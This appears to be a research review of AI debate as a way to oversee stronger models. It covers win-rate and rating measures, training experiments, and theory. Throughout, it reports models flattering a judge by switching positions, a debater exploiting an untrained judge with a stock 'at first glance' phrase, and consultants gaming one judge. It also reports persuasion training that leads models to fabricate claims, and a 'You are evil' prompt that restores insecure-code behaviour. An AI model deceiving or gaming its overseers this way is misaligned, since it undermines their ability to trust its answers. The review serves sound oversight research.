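If a debater wins 70% of its debates when it has the correct answer and 45% when it has the incorrect one, its correct-side advantage is the difference, 25 percentage points. When two copies of the same model debate, the advantage follows from the judge's accuracy. If the judge is right 76% of the time, the model wins 76% of its debates with the correct answer and 24% with the incorrect one, an advantage of 52 points. If the judge guesses, the advantage is zero.

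Win rates are hard to compare between debaters who faced different opponents. Khan and colleagues therefore also calculated Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should beat the second with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

For example, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141 when it picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts, and GPT-3.5 was rated −60 with the same method. With a gap of 201 points, GPT-4-Turbo should win 1/(1 + 10^(−201/400)) of their debates, or about 76%.

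Khan and colleagues measure the correct side's advantage in rating points by treating each debater as two players, one that always defends the correct answer and one that always defends the incorrect answer. The advantage is the first player's rating minus the second's. If a judge is right 76% of the time when a model debates a copy of itself, the correct side has an advantage of about 200 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5.

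Ratings follow the logarithm of the odds, the scale that Roger considered natural for rewards. Near 100%, an advantage can therefore keep growing in ratings while the win rate hardly changes. Going from 90% to 99%, for example, adds nine percentage points but more than 400 rating points.

### Does skill help the truth more than falsehood?

Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters built from four language models. Some debaters picked the most persuasive of several drafts, and others revised a draft after another model criticised it. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, which covered 291 questions about the QuALITY stories. In every pairing, each debater defended both answers, so neither could gain from getting the easier one.

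The models had higher ratings when arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, and the gap was wider for more persuasive debaters, those with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with other judges and conclude that telling the truth is probably easier than lying in debates about these stories.

Kenton and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2024 on a wider range of tasks, and confirmed only part of the result.

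| | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 20, built from four models | 5, built from four models |
| Questions | Stories that the judge could not read | Tasks with a hidden article, and tasks with nothing hidden |
| Length of debate | Three rounds | Opening statements only |
| Main judge | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| Did the correct side have an advantage? | Yes | Yes, for every debater |
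| Did the advantage grow with overall rating? | Yes | Slightly with a hidden article, with no clear trend otherwise |

The rating gaps in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Kenton and colleagues used 500 instead of 400 in the rating formula. On their scale, a 200-point gap means a win probability of about 72%, rather than 76%.

The two studies roughly agree about tasks where the judge cannot read the source. Only Kenton and colleagues measured debaters' ratings on mathematics, logic or science questions, where the judge sees everything the debaters see, so the lack of a clear trend on those questions does not contradict Khan and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge relies less on the debaters in those tasks. A trend would also be harder to detect there, because there were only five debaters and their ratings were closer together.

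Part of the truth's advantage in the story debates came from a program that marked whether debaters' quotations from the story were genuine. Khan and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when they saw only the arguments, because debaters with the wrong answer could lie more easily, and more accurate when they saw only the quotations than when they saw both. Without a way to check evidence, they note, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. Questions in logic or ethics have no comparable text to quote, so this kind of check isn't available for them.

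Irving and colleagues claim that a lie is harder to tell than to refute, but debaters can't refute each other in opening statements they write at the same time. Kenton and colleagues' ratings are based on such statements, so they measure only whether a true answer makes a better opening case. Using opening statements may not have changed the result much, since neither study found that extra rounds made judges more accurate in debates.

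A rating also depends on the judge's preferences. GPT-3.5 did worse than Kenton and colleagues expected from its general ability, and they suspect that the Gemini judges preferred arguments from their own family of models. Khan and colleagues found a similar problem when people judged two of the weaker debaters. Claude 2.1, picking from four drafts, had a rating of 79, which is 139 points above GPT-3.5 and implies that it should win 69% of their debates. But human judges had very similar results with the two debaters. The judges did better with GPT-4-Turbo, so the general pattern held, but ratings from a model judge are only a rough guide to what persuades people.

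### A measure that also covers a lone adviser

In a debate between two copies of a model, the correct-side advantage and the judge's accuracy carry the same information. With a lone adviser, they can come apart. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore propose a measure called the agent score difference, or ASD:

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

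p_true is the probability the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives the false answer after a model has argued for that one. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1.

For their results, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a Brier score, which avoids infinite values when a probability is zero. Their formula for this version simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false), so it ranges from −2 to 2. This is twice Youden's J, with the judge's probabilities in place of yes-or-no verdicts.

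They have two objections to judge accuracy, one of which is that it rewards blind trust. They describe a method called OpenTrust, in which the model picks its answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score higher than most real supervision by a weak judge. OpenTrust's ASD is zero, because the judge believes a false answer as firmly as a true one.

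Their other objection is to the comparisons that accuracy requires. A judge working alone may have less information than a judge who has heard a debate, and a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. Researchers could compare debate with open consultancy, but the result would then depend on how often today's models choose the truth, and later models may choose it more or less often. The ASD avoids both problems because it compares two sessions under the same method, one with a true answer and one with a false one, and makes no assumption about how often a model would pick either.

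The measure was tried on 100 school mathematics problems, with plausible wrong answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge was GPT-4o-mini. The debaters and consultants were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek V3.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone, rewarding whoever agrees with it | 1.24 |
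| One argument for one answer, with no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, in which the judge may ask questions, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate gave the true answer the largest advantage, but only by a small margin. Converted back into probabilities, the judge's average confidence in the true answer was 81% when the judge worked alone and 85% or 86% after a debate with simultaneous speeches. A single argument gave the truth about the same advantage as no argument.

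Consultancy did far worse. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that asking questions gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge, but a difference in prompts may also account for some of the gap. The consultants were told that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it did not matter whether their answers or arguments were correct, while the other models were asked to argue as well as they could that their answer was right.

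The truth's advantage grew with the models' persuasiveness in all four versions of debate. This extends Khan and colleagues' finding to questions where the judge has the full problem, although a trend across five debaters is weak evidence. The advantage also grew when the judge read a single argument, so the pattern may not require an opponent. In consultancy, the advantage grew with persuasiveness in some versions and shrank in others.

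Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also turn the measure into a prediction of what a model would choose if it were free to. They assume that it defends the truth with probability

e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β))

where β says how randomly the model chooses. With an ASD of 0.29 and a β of 1, it would defend the truth 57% of the time. As β approaches zero, it would always pick whichever answer scores higher. The prediction uses an average, however, and a free model can choose differently on each question. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future studies look at the worst cases as well as the average.

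### Models that argue badly for falsehoods

All these measurements compare how well a model defends a true answer with how well it defends a false one. The true answer will seem to have an advantage if it is easier to support, but also if the model is bad at arguing for false answers.

Khan and colleagues saw this problem often enough to name it a "self-defeating bias". Debaters and consultants with the wrong answer would concede or point out the error they had just introduced to make the answer fit. Concessions inflate both the correct side's advantage and judge accuracy.

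They attribute the behaviour to RLHF, which encourages honesty, and they failed to remove it with better prompts on exam questions and mathematics. The behaviour depended on small details. For example, rewording part of the consultant's prompt added concessions on another 3% of questions. They recommend QuALITY partly because a long story nearly always contains something to quote in favour of the most tempting wrong answer. They also advise against telling a debater that its answer is wrong, because this makes a concession more likely.

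Two results suggest that bad lying is not the whole explanation. When Khan and colleagues let debaters pick from more drafts, the least persuasive drafts dropped out, presumably including most of the concessions. The correct side's advantage grew, although it should have shrunk if it had come only from clumsy lies. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the debaters were humans, whom no developer had trained to be honest, and the judges were still right 84% of the time, a 68-point advantage for the correct side.

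Neither result settles the question. Picking the best of 16 drafts cannot produce a skill that appears in none of them, and the same method improved lone consultants' defense of wrong answers more than their defense of right ones. The human debates also used verified quotations from a story, so they cannot show whether the truth keeps its advantage without such quotations. A more direct test would use models trained to be helpful but not specifically honest, as Khan's and Kenton's teams both suggest.

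### Debates about moral questions and opinions

A model usually believes the correct answer. When Kenton and colleagues asked Gemini Pro 1.5 directly, it was right on 84% of the text-only questions where the judge could see everything. Most debaters arguing for the correct answer therefore also believed it, so if the correct side wins more often, that could be partly because its debater believes what it is arguing.

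Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied belief separately from truth by using questions with no answer key. Of their original 300 questions, which came from three existing sets, 250 were moral or causal scenarios, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. The other 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

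The four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) had to take a clear position in at most 50 words. A model's most frequent answer out of five counted as its belief. The debates used the 145 questions that passed a rewording test.

The models almost always gave the same answer when a question was repeated. Carro and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and about 1.10 when it divides its answers evenly among the two positions and a refusal. The four averages were between 0.01 and 0.02. The models also followed recognisable priorities, such as consistently putting obeying the law above keeping a promise. Their positions were therefore stable, which is a minimum requirement for calling them beliefs.

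The debates came in two forms. Each had three turns per debater, of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged them all.

- In simultaneous debates, neither debater saw the other's speech until the next turn. Every pair of models debated every question twice, so that each model defended both positions, and the judge read each debate in both orders.
- In sequential debates, one model chose its position and spoke first. The other had to defend the opposite and could reply within the same turn. The pair then repeated the debate with the other model choosing.

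They also ran consultancies in which a single model defended each position in turn and answered the judge's questions.

### Choosing the position the judge would like

Before the model chose a side in a sequential debate or a consultancy, the experimenters described the judge to it. They wrote each description to clash with the model's belief. In one case, the model had put duty above retribution, so they described a vindictive judge who sympathised with vigilantes. In the prompt, they told the model that its goal was to convince the judge and win.

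When given such a description, the models often abandoned their own position for the one the judge would presumably prefer. They rarely did so without it, even though the prompt still told them to win. The difference was significant in both settings (p < 0.0001).

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they would face no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often before a debate. Carro and colleagues had expected more switching before a debate. A model that expects a rebuttal has a reason to choose the position it can defend best, but that may be the one it believes or the one the judge already favours.

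The answer a model chooses is therefore not necessarily the one it believes. Carro and colleagues call the switching sycophancy, meaning telling people what they want to hear. In this experiment, switching was also a sensible way to follow the prompt, which included an instruction to win but none about sincerity.

In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, the protagonist's answer came from asking the question without mentioning a judge or a contest. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that this answer is a reasonable guide to which side a model would choose to defend when it knows nothing about its judge, since models seldom switched in that case. It would be a poor guide if the model knew the judge's views, and models can learn a good deal about a judge from repeated verdicts.

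The sequential debates also put the chosen position at a disadvantage, because the model that chose always spoke first and the judge favoured whoever spoke second. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, so the second speaker would have won about 145 if speaking order made no difference. It won significantly more than that in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Varying who opens, or having both debaters speak at once, would keep speaking order from skewing the results for chosen positions.

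### Believed positions won more often

o3 was by far the best debater overall. In simultaneous debates its rating was 110.7, compared with 12.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35.3 for GPT-4o and −88.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Under the rating formula, o3 had a 76% chance of beating Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it won 80% of their debates.

Carro and colleagues then split each model into two players, as Khan and colleagues had done, but by whether the model believed the answer it defended instead of whether the answer was correct. All four models had higher ratings when they defended what they believed. In the sequential debates, the gap was fairly small for o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash and large for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as o3 when both defended their beliefs, but had a lower rating overall because its rating dropped so much when it argued against them.

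Carro and colleagues were able to separate belief from choice in the consultancies, which they sorted by whether the model had selected its position or been assigned it, and by whether the model believed the position. Believed positions won more often whether or not the model had selected them. Choosing a position to suit the judge did not make up for not believing it, at least with this judge.

But the published prompts for the opening speeches told the models that they were addressing the described judge, while the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told only to be analytical and objective. It had no instructions to be vindictive or to hold any other view from the descriptions. A model arguing against its belief was therefore addressing a sympathetic extremist, while a model defending its belief was trying to persuade a hostile listener. Trying to persuade a hostile listener may have produced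 arguments that a neutral judge found more reasonable, which could create a belief advantage even if belief itself had no effect.

### The second judge's preference

Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare individual arguments outside the debates. Each pair contained a model's argument for its own belief and the same model's argument for the opposite position. GPT-5-chat was not told which was which.

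The second judge preferred the arguments that models made against their own beliefs, rating them higher on relevance to the topic, clarity, and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). The models also attacked their opponents somewhat more when arguing against their beliefs. So the second judge gave higher ratings to the arguments for the positions that tended to lose.

Carro and colleagues suggest an explanation from human psychology. Lying takes effort, and people who lie often tell longer, more elaborate stories, which may look like better arguments. They doubt whether this carries over to language models. A simpler possibility is that a model defending an unpopular position has more to prove, so it brings more evidence and engages more with the other side.

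In either case, the result makes the belief advantage harder to explain by the quality of the arguments. If sincerity helped models win by making their arguments clearer or better supported, GPT-5-chat should have judged those arguments to be better. The two judges may have different standards, and an argument may work better in a debate than on its own. The position itself may also have influenced the verdict more than the quality of the arguments for it.

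### Did the judge already agree?

Carro and colleagues take the belief advantage as evidence that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, which is the premise behind debate. The judge's behaviour gives reason to doubt this. The researchers checked how consistently the judge favoured one position on each question, regardless of which models were debating.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Average share for the more common verdict | Expected share if the judge tossed a coin |
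|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The last column shows the consistency expected from coin flips, calculated from the number of verdicts. A coin rarely lands heads exactly half the time, so the more common verdict always has a share of at least 50% and usually more. The judge's consistency is well above this chance level, most clearly in the debates. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

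A judge that ignored the arguments and always voted for its own opinion could create a belief advantage even if no model argued better for what it believed. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs on 80% of the questions, the believed position would win 80% of the debates and the opposite position 20%. That is a belief advantage of 60 percentage points, or about 240 rating points.

Carro and colleagues selected questions in a way that makes such agreement likely. They kept only those on which four models from three companies held firm positions, which removed many of the closely balanced questions. The remaining questions included whether a judge should take a bribe to free a defendant and whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he doesn't have. A debater arguing against its belief on the first question has to recommend taking the bribe. Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably have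 rejected that recommendation whether or not the opposing debater was sincere.

The judge's opinion cannot explain all of the results, because o3 won far more often than the other three models and the belief advantage varied between models. If the judge's opinion had decided every debate and the four models had shared the same beliefs, they would all have had the same overall rating and the same belief advantage. Some of the consistency could also come from the questions, if one position has better arguments available no matter who presents them, but that would not show that sincerity helps either.

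A better test would take a question on which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 disagree and have each defend the same position against the same opponent. If belief helps, each model should do better with the position it holds, after allowing for their difference in skill. Experimenters could also ask the judge for its opinion before the debate, as they did with the debaters, and count how often the arguments changed its mind. Carro and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's beliefs in future work.

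Even if the side a model believes does win more often, this helps the judge only when the model is right. Suppose a model is right on 84% of questions and the side it believes wins 70% of debates, with nothing else affecting the verdict. The correct side then wins about 64% of debates overall (0.84 × 70% + 0.16 × 30%), but only 30% on questions the model gets wrong. Judges in Kenton and colleagues' open debates were also less accurate when the protagonist was wrong, although those questions were probably harder.

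## What each rule rewards in training

If true answers win more debates than false ones, training a model to win might make its own answers truer. Whether it does depends on whether the model picks the answer it defends. Any debater can change how it argues, but only one that picks its answer can also change which answer it gives.

### Arguing and choosing

Take a question with one true answer and one false one. Let w_T be the model's win rate when it defends the true answer, and w_F its win rate with the false one. If the experimenter assigns each answer half the time and a win is worth one point, the model earns on average

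(w_T + w_F) / 2

A better defence of the false answer raises this average as much as an equal improvement in defending the true one. The formula doesn't include the model's own opinion, so the reward doesn't directly train the answer the model would give if simply asked. That answer could still change as a side effect, because the same network writes the arguments and answers the questions.

Now let the model pick, and let q be the probability that it picks the true answer. Its average reward becomes

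q × w_T + (1 − q) × w_F

The model's overall win rate is w_F + q × (w_T − w_F), where q is how often it chooses the true answer, and w_T and w_F are its win rates with the true and false answers. If it wins 70% of its debates with the true answer and 45% with the false one, raising q from 50% to 60% adds 2.5 points to its overall win rate, so training rewards choosing the true answer. If the win rates were reversed, training would reward choosing the false answer, and if they were equal, the reward would not affect the choice.

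### An average can hide the exceptions

Suppose the true side wins 80% of debates on eight questions and 40% on two others. It wins 72% on average, but the false side wins 60% of debates on the last two questions, so a model rewarded for winning does better by defending the false answer on those two.

| How the model chooses | Share of debates won | Share of answers that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Always defends the truth | 72% | 100% |
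| Defends the truth on the eight and on one of the two | 74% | 90% |
| Picks whichever side wins more often | 76% | 80% |

If a model began with 90% of its answers right, training would therefore raise its reward by two points but lower its accuracy by ten.

This assumes the model can distinguish the two questions from the other eight. If it can't, it does best by telling the truth on all ten. A model may also learn the general rule before the exceptions. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the pressure on a choice is proportional to q × (1 − q) × (w_T − w_F). The gap w_T − w_F is 60 points on the eight questions and −20 points on the two, so the model learns to tell the truth on the eight faster than it learns to give false answers to the two. If it starts at 70% on every question and learns about each one separately, its accuracy rises to about 83% and then falls back towards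 80%. Kenton and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall when they trained a single model on a judge's approval, and exceptions of this kind are one possible reason.

The same 72% average is compatible with very different results, depending on how the wins are spread over the questions.

| How often the true side wins | Accuracy of the best chooser |
|---|---|
| 72% on every question | 100% |
| 80% on eight questions in ten, 40% on two | 80% |
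| Always on 72 questions in 100, never on 28 | 72% |
| Always on 44 questions in 100, just under half the time on 56 | 44% |

To predict what a free model will learn, we therefore need to know the share of questions on which the truth wins more than half of its debates, not just the truth's average advantage.

Open questions add a further problem because they have many wrong answers. Suppose a question has ten wrong answers, and the true answer wins 90% of debates against each of nine but only 45% against the tenth. If an experimenter picks the wrong answer at random, the true answer wins 85.5% of debates on average. A model that chooses for itself has no reason to pick at random, because it wins 55% of debates against the true answer with the tenth wrong answer and only 10% with any of the others.

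Experiments on the QuALITY stories partly allow for this by pairing the correct answer with the wrong answer annotators found most tempting. But the wrong answer that most tempts a person skimming a story may not be the easiest to argue for in front of a judge who can't read the story.

### Training both sides of a story question

The earlier attempts to train debaters used assigned answers. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan trained a version of Claude 2 on 1,586 QuALITY questions and kept 500 others for testing. The model wrote its argument for each answer without seeing the other one. Each argument earned a zero-sum reward based on the judge's scores, plus a score from a preference model, which stands in for human raters. Further experiments showed that the preference model's score was unnecessary. The judge's part of the reward always averages zero, so it can't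 be used to tell whether the debater is improving, and Radhakrishnan instead measured progress by matching later versions of the debater against earlier ones.

The later versions won more often. Radhakrishnan also read about 30 debates informally, without knowing which version had written them, and found that the model had become better at finding evidence for whichever answer it had to defend.

He trained the judge at the same time, using the answer key. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A second judge, which saw only the questions and the two answers, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge did not improve by getting better at guessing without the arguments.

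These figures give little evidence about the effect of training the debaters, because each one averages over the same set of weaker and stronger debaters and only the judge changes. When Radhakrishnan compared debaters of different strength before the same judge, he found no strong relationship between their skill and the judge's accuracy. He suspected this was because the models were not yet capable enough.

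In the first runs, which used an untrained judge, the debater found a stock phrase that persuaded the judge. When defending a wrong answer, it conceded that the correct answer might seem right "at first glance", then claimed that the passage better supported its own. Training the judge alongside the debater removed the problem. The episode fits the formula for assigned answers, which rewards a trick that works only for falsehoods as much as it rewards a sound argument for the truth.

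### A gain from training the debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters, so any change in accuracy had to come from the debaters. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and first trained it to imitate debate transcripts by people and GPT-4. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. Before fine-tuning, it had sided with lone consultants 72% of the time.

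Each debater gave two speeches and could reply to its opponent only in the second. The training worked as follows:

1. The model debates a copy of itself, and the experimenters pick one side at random to learn from.
2. Whenever that side has to speak, the model writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each.
3. The judge scores every finished debate. A speech's reward is the judge's average confidence in that side over all the debates that follow from the speech.
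4. The model learns to prefer the better speech of each pair, by a method called direct preference optimisation.

In the usual form of this method, the model learns only which of two texts is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two speeches, the model should prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If one speech leads to an average confidence of 70% and the other to 50%, the target is a preference of about 80% for the first.

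Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer to the same question, so the model learns which defence is stronger but not whether it would have done better defending the other answer. Arnesen and colleagues did not use an answer key to reward the debaters.

The final model won 67% of its debates against the other versions, while the version that had only imitated transcripts won 31%. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the final model than with the imitator (p < 10⁻⁶). Because these debates were between copies of one model, the correct side's advantage grew by twice as much, eight points, even though training had rewarded both sides equally.

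That would increase the reward for choosing the truth for a debater that later picked its own answers. But accuracy averaged 77% over all versions, and with that average, the same calculation as in the table shows that the best chooser could be right anywhere from 54% to 100% of the time.

Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant to convince the same judge without an opponent. The judge sided with it 36% of the time at first and about half after training, but became no more accurate. They then tested three ways of using the consultant, to see why debate had done better.

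| Method | What the judge reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, by consultants who never see each other's speeches | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, by debaters trained against each other | 77% |

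Most of the nine-point lead over single consultancy comes from hearing both sides. Only two points depend on whether the debaters trained against each other or could reply. Replies seem to have contributed little, since judges were just as accurate after debates with one speech per side. Irving and colleagues had expected much of the benefit to come from refutation.

Training against an opponent changed how the models argued. The final debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitator did. The final consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this estimate was very noisy, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. The consultant's tricks also worked less well on a different judge, GPT-4o. GPT-4o's verdicts on the debaters closely matched those of the original judge (a correlation of 0.98), but its verdicts on the consultants matched much less well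 (0.51). This suggests that the consultant had learned to exploit one particular judge, while the debater had learned to give evidence that would persuade others too.

The result covers one small model and one kind of question, where the debater's main advantage is that it can read the story. It is still the clearest evidence that training on assigned answers can help a judge.

### Could practice at defending falsehoods spread?

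A model that trains on assigned answers spends half its time making the best case it can for something false, which Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid. This training might also make the model less honest when nobody has assigned it a side. No published experiment seems to have tested this for debate, but several have tested related kinds of training.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model always had to argue for conviction, using a fixed list of evidence, and was rewarded for how much it increased a juror model's belief that the defendant should be convicted. After 100 training steps with a sceptical juror, it fabricated more than six claims per case, up from about one.

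The models also invented more facts in tasks outside their training, when they had to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to change their diet. Later versions of a model accepted more of the same invented claims as true than earlier versions did, even when they were asked outside the trial. This is the most worrying finding for debate, because it suggests that training to persuade can damage a model's judgement as well as its honesty.

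Wei and colleagues' trials had no defence lawyer, so the experiment resembles consultancy more than debate. An opponent might have exposed the fabrications, and Arnesen and colleagues' debaters used more evidence after training. The house and diet tasks also called for persuasion, so the experiment does not show how the models would answer an ordinary question. Another Qwen model identified the fabrications and may have made mistakes.

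A rival does not always prevent the problem. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two copies of a model write competing sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts, and trained the model on whichever version a simulated audience preferred. They told the models to stay truthful. Harmful content still became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered two models, two training methods and five kinds of harmful content. For example, the share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the two exceptions, disinformation in the other model's posts became less common. The rivals could not answer each other and the audience could not easily check their claims, so the setting lacked much of what is supposed to keep debaters honest.

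Neither experiment shows that assigning the answer causes the damage, because both rewarded persuasion, and a debater that picks its own answer receives the same reward. Assigning answers adds risk because the debater repeatedly writes falsehoods. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that models became more deceptive in other settings after fine-tuning on wrong mathematics, bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on insecure code lowered one model's score on a test of honesty about disinformation from 71.2 to 36.8, although training on wrong mathematics raised scores on that test. But the training texts presented the bad content as ordinary answers, whereas an assigned debater argues for a falsehood because it was instructed to defend that answer.

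That instruction might limit the damage. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that a model learns less of an unwanted behaviour if the training prompts explicitly ask for it. For example, to keep a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, they told it during training to write code that passes the given tests and fails on other inputs. When later prompts left out this instruction, the model cheated less than one trained without it. The technique reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four of their settings.

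By analogy, a debater told to defend an answer might learn to argue for falsehoods only when someone tells it to. A debater that chooses a false answer because the judge likes it has no such instruction, so its dishonesty might spread more easily to other settings. The usual objection to assigned answers would then apply more to self-chosen ones, but nobody has tested this on debaters.

The protection may also be fragile. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), used a similar technique on models trained to write insecure code. The models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back. Even an instruction that mentioned writing insecure code brought some of it back. A debate-trained model might likewise start advocating when a user's request resembles a debate prompt.

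In a direct test, experimenters would train one copy of a model to debate with assigned answers and another with answers it chooses, using the same questions and judge. They would then ask both copies ordinary questions outside a debate and compare how often each says things it had previously known to be false.

### What should the opponent try to minimise?

The formula for chosen answers treats win rates as fixed, but a model in training has to discover which arguments the judge accepts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a learning problem. In each round, a proposer answers a yes-or-no question, the proposer and a critic exchange arguments, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. The models see the verdict but never the correct answer. They know what kinds of judge are possible, but not which one they have.

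The theory initially assumes that the judge is sound, meaning that for every question, only the true answer has a line of argument that wins whatever the critic replies. If both models already knew how the judge decides, the proposer could win every round by telling the truth. Before the proposer has learned this, it may win with a false answer because the critic fails to give the right reply.

A model's worst-case loss is the number of rounds it could lose against the strongest possible opponent. Lechner and colleagues show that minimising this loss gives the critic no guidance. In the worst case, the proposer gives a true answer with an unbeatable argument every time, and the critic loses every round whatever it does. Every critic strategy therefore has the same worst-case loss, including always helping the proposer to win.

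Regret solves this by leaving out the losses a model could not have avoided. Suppose that in 70 of 100 rounds the proposer gives the true answer with an unbeatable argument. The critic loses those 70 rounds but has no regret about them. They also contain no false answers, so any false answers must be among the other 30 rounds. In each of those, either the proposer loses or the critic loses a round that was not hopeless. The two models' regrets therefore add up to 30, and the number of false answers cannot exceed that. In general,

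number of false answers ≤ proposer's regret + critic's regret

If each model keeps its worst-case regret low, the proposer cannot give many false answers.

Lechner and colleagues show how much this matters using a single repeated question. The proposer chooses one of two answers and one of two arguments. If it uses the sound argument, the judge gives the correct verdict whatever the critic replies. With the other argument, the judge follows the critic. The proposer starts with a random combination and changes it only after losing.

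Every critic strategy has the same worst-case loss, so a critic that always supports the proposer is optimal by that measure. But one time in four, the proposer starts with the false answer and the unsound argument. With this critic, the judge accepts the answer, so the proposer never has a reason to change. Over 1,000 rounds, the proposer gives at least 250 false answers on average. A critic that minimises regret always argues for the opposite verdict, so the proposer loses with every combination except the true answer and the sound argument. The proposer finds that combination after an average of 1.5 losses, and gives at most 1.5 false answers on average.

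The result is mainly a problem for mathematical statements of debate's goal, and less so for the rewards used in experiments. A critic that earned a point for each rejection would lose every round in which it supported the unsound argument, when it could have won by objecting. Reinforcement learning would probably teach it to object, because training depends on the rounds the critic plays rather than on the worst case.

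Opposing models can have low regret and still learn less effectively than cooperating ones. In another constructed example, opponents that minimise their worst-case regret can give false answers in half of all rounds, while two cooperating models give at most one false answer. The cooperating critic chooses its replies to find out how the judge decides, whereas an opponent chooses them only to win. Such cooperation assumes that both models aim to find the truth, which a supervisor cannot assume of untrusted models.

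Lechner and colleagues also consider a judge that sometimes errs. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is told the answer after each guess, a few wrong labels cause only about the same number of extra mistakes in the long run. But in debate, for some problems that cooperating models could learn from a perfect judge with at most d mistakes, k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. The judge in Arnesen and colleagues' debates was wrong on almost a quarter of the questions, so with a judge like that, k would keep growing throughout training.

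## What happened when models were trained on their own answers

Most of the training experiments described so far assigned debaters the answers they defended. In 2026, researchers began rewarding models for defending answers they had worked out themselves. In the main experiment, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (August 2026) trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems and rewarded it for convincing a weaker model, the judge, that its solutions were right. They kept the answer key out of the debate training so they could use it to measure whether learning to convince the judge also made the model's answers more accurate.

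### One model in two roles

The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and each has one final answer. The model in training was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems, which were held back from training, by itself. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

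Kenton and colleagues compared three kinds of training:

- **No critic.** The proposer writes a solution and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct. This is open consultancy without a fixed list of answers.
- **Debate.** A critic, played by the same model, reads the solution and comments on it before the judge decides.
- **Answer key.** The proposer earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This run shows roughly how well the model could do with perfect feedback.

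The proposer's reward was r, the share of the judge's votes it received, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. For each problem, the training procedure picked the proposer's or the critic's turn at random, sampled several versions of it, and reinforced those with higher rewards. About half of the training therefore taught the model to solve problems, and the rest taught it to criticise solutions.

Unlike in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the model can reach different answers when it attempts the same problem several times, so the reward can teach it which answer to give. Kenton and colleagues explain in a blog post that after training, they keep only the proposer's first response from the debate.

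### Two points higher, and no collapse

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

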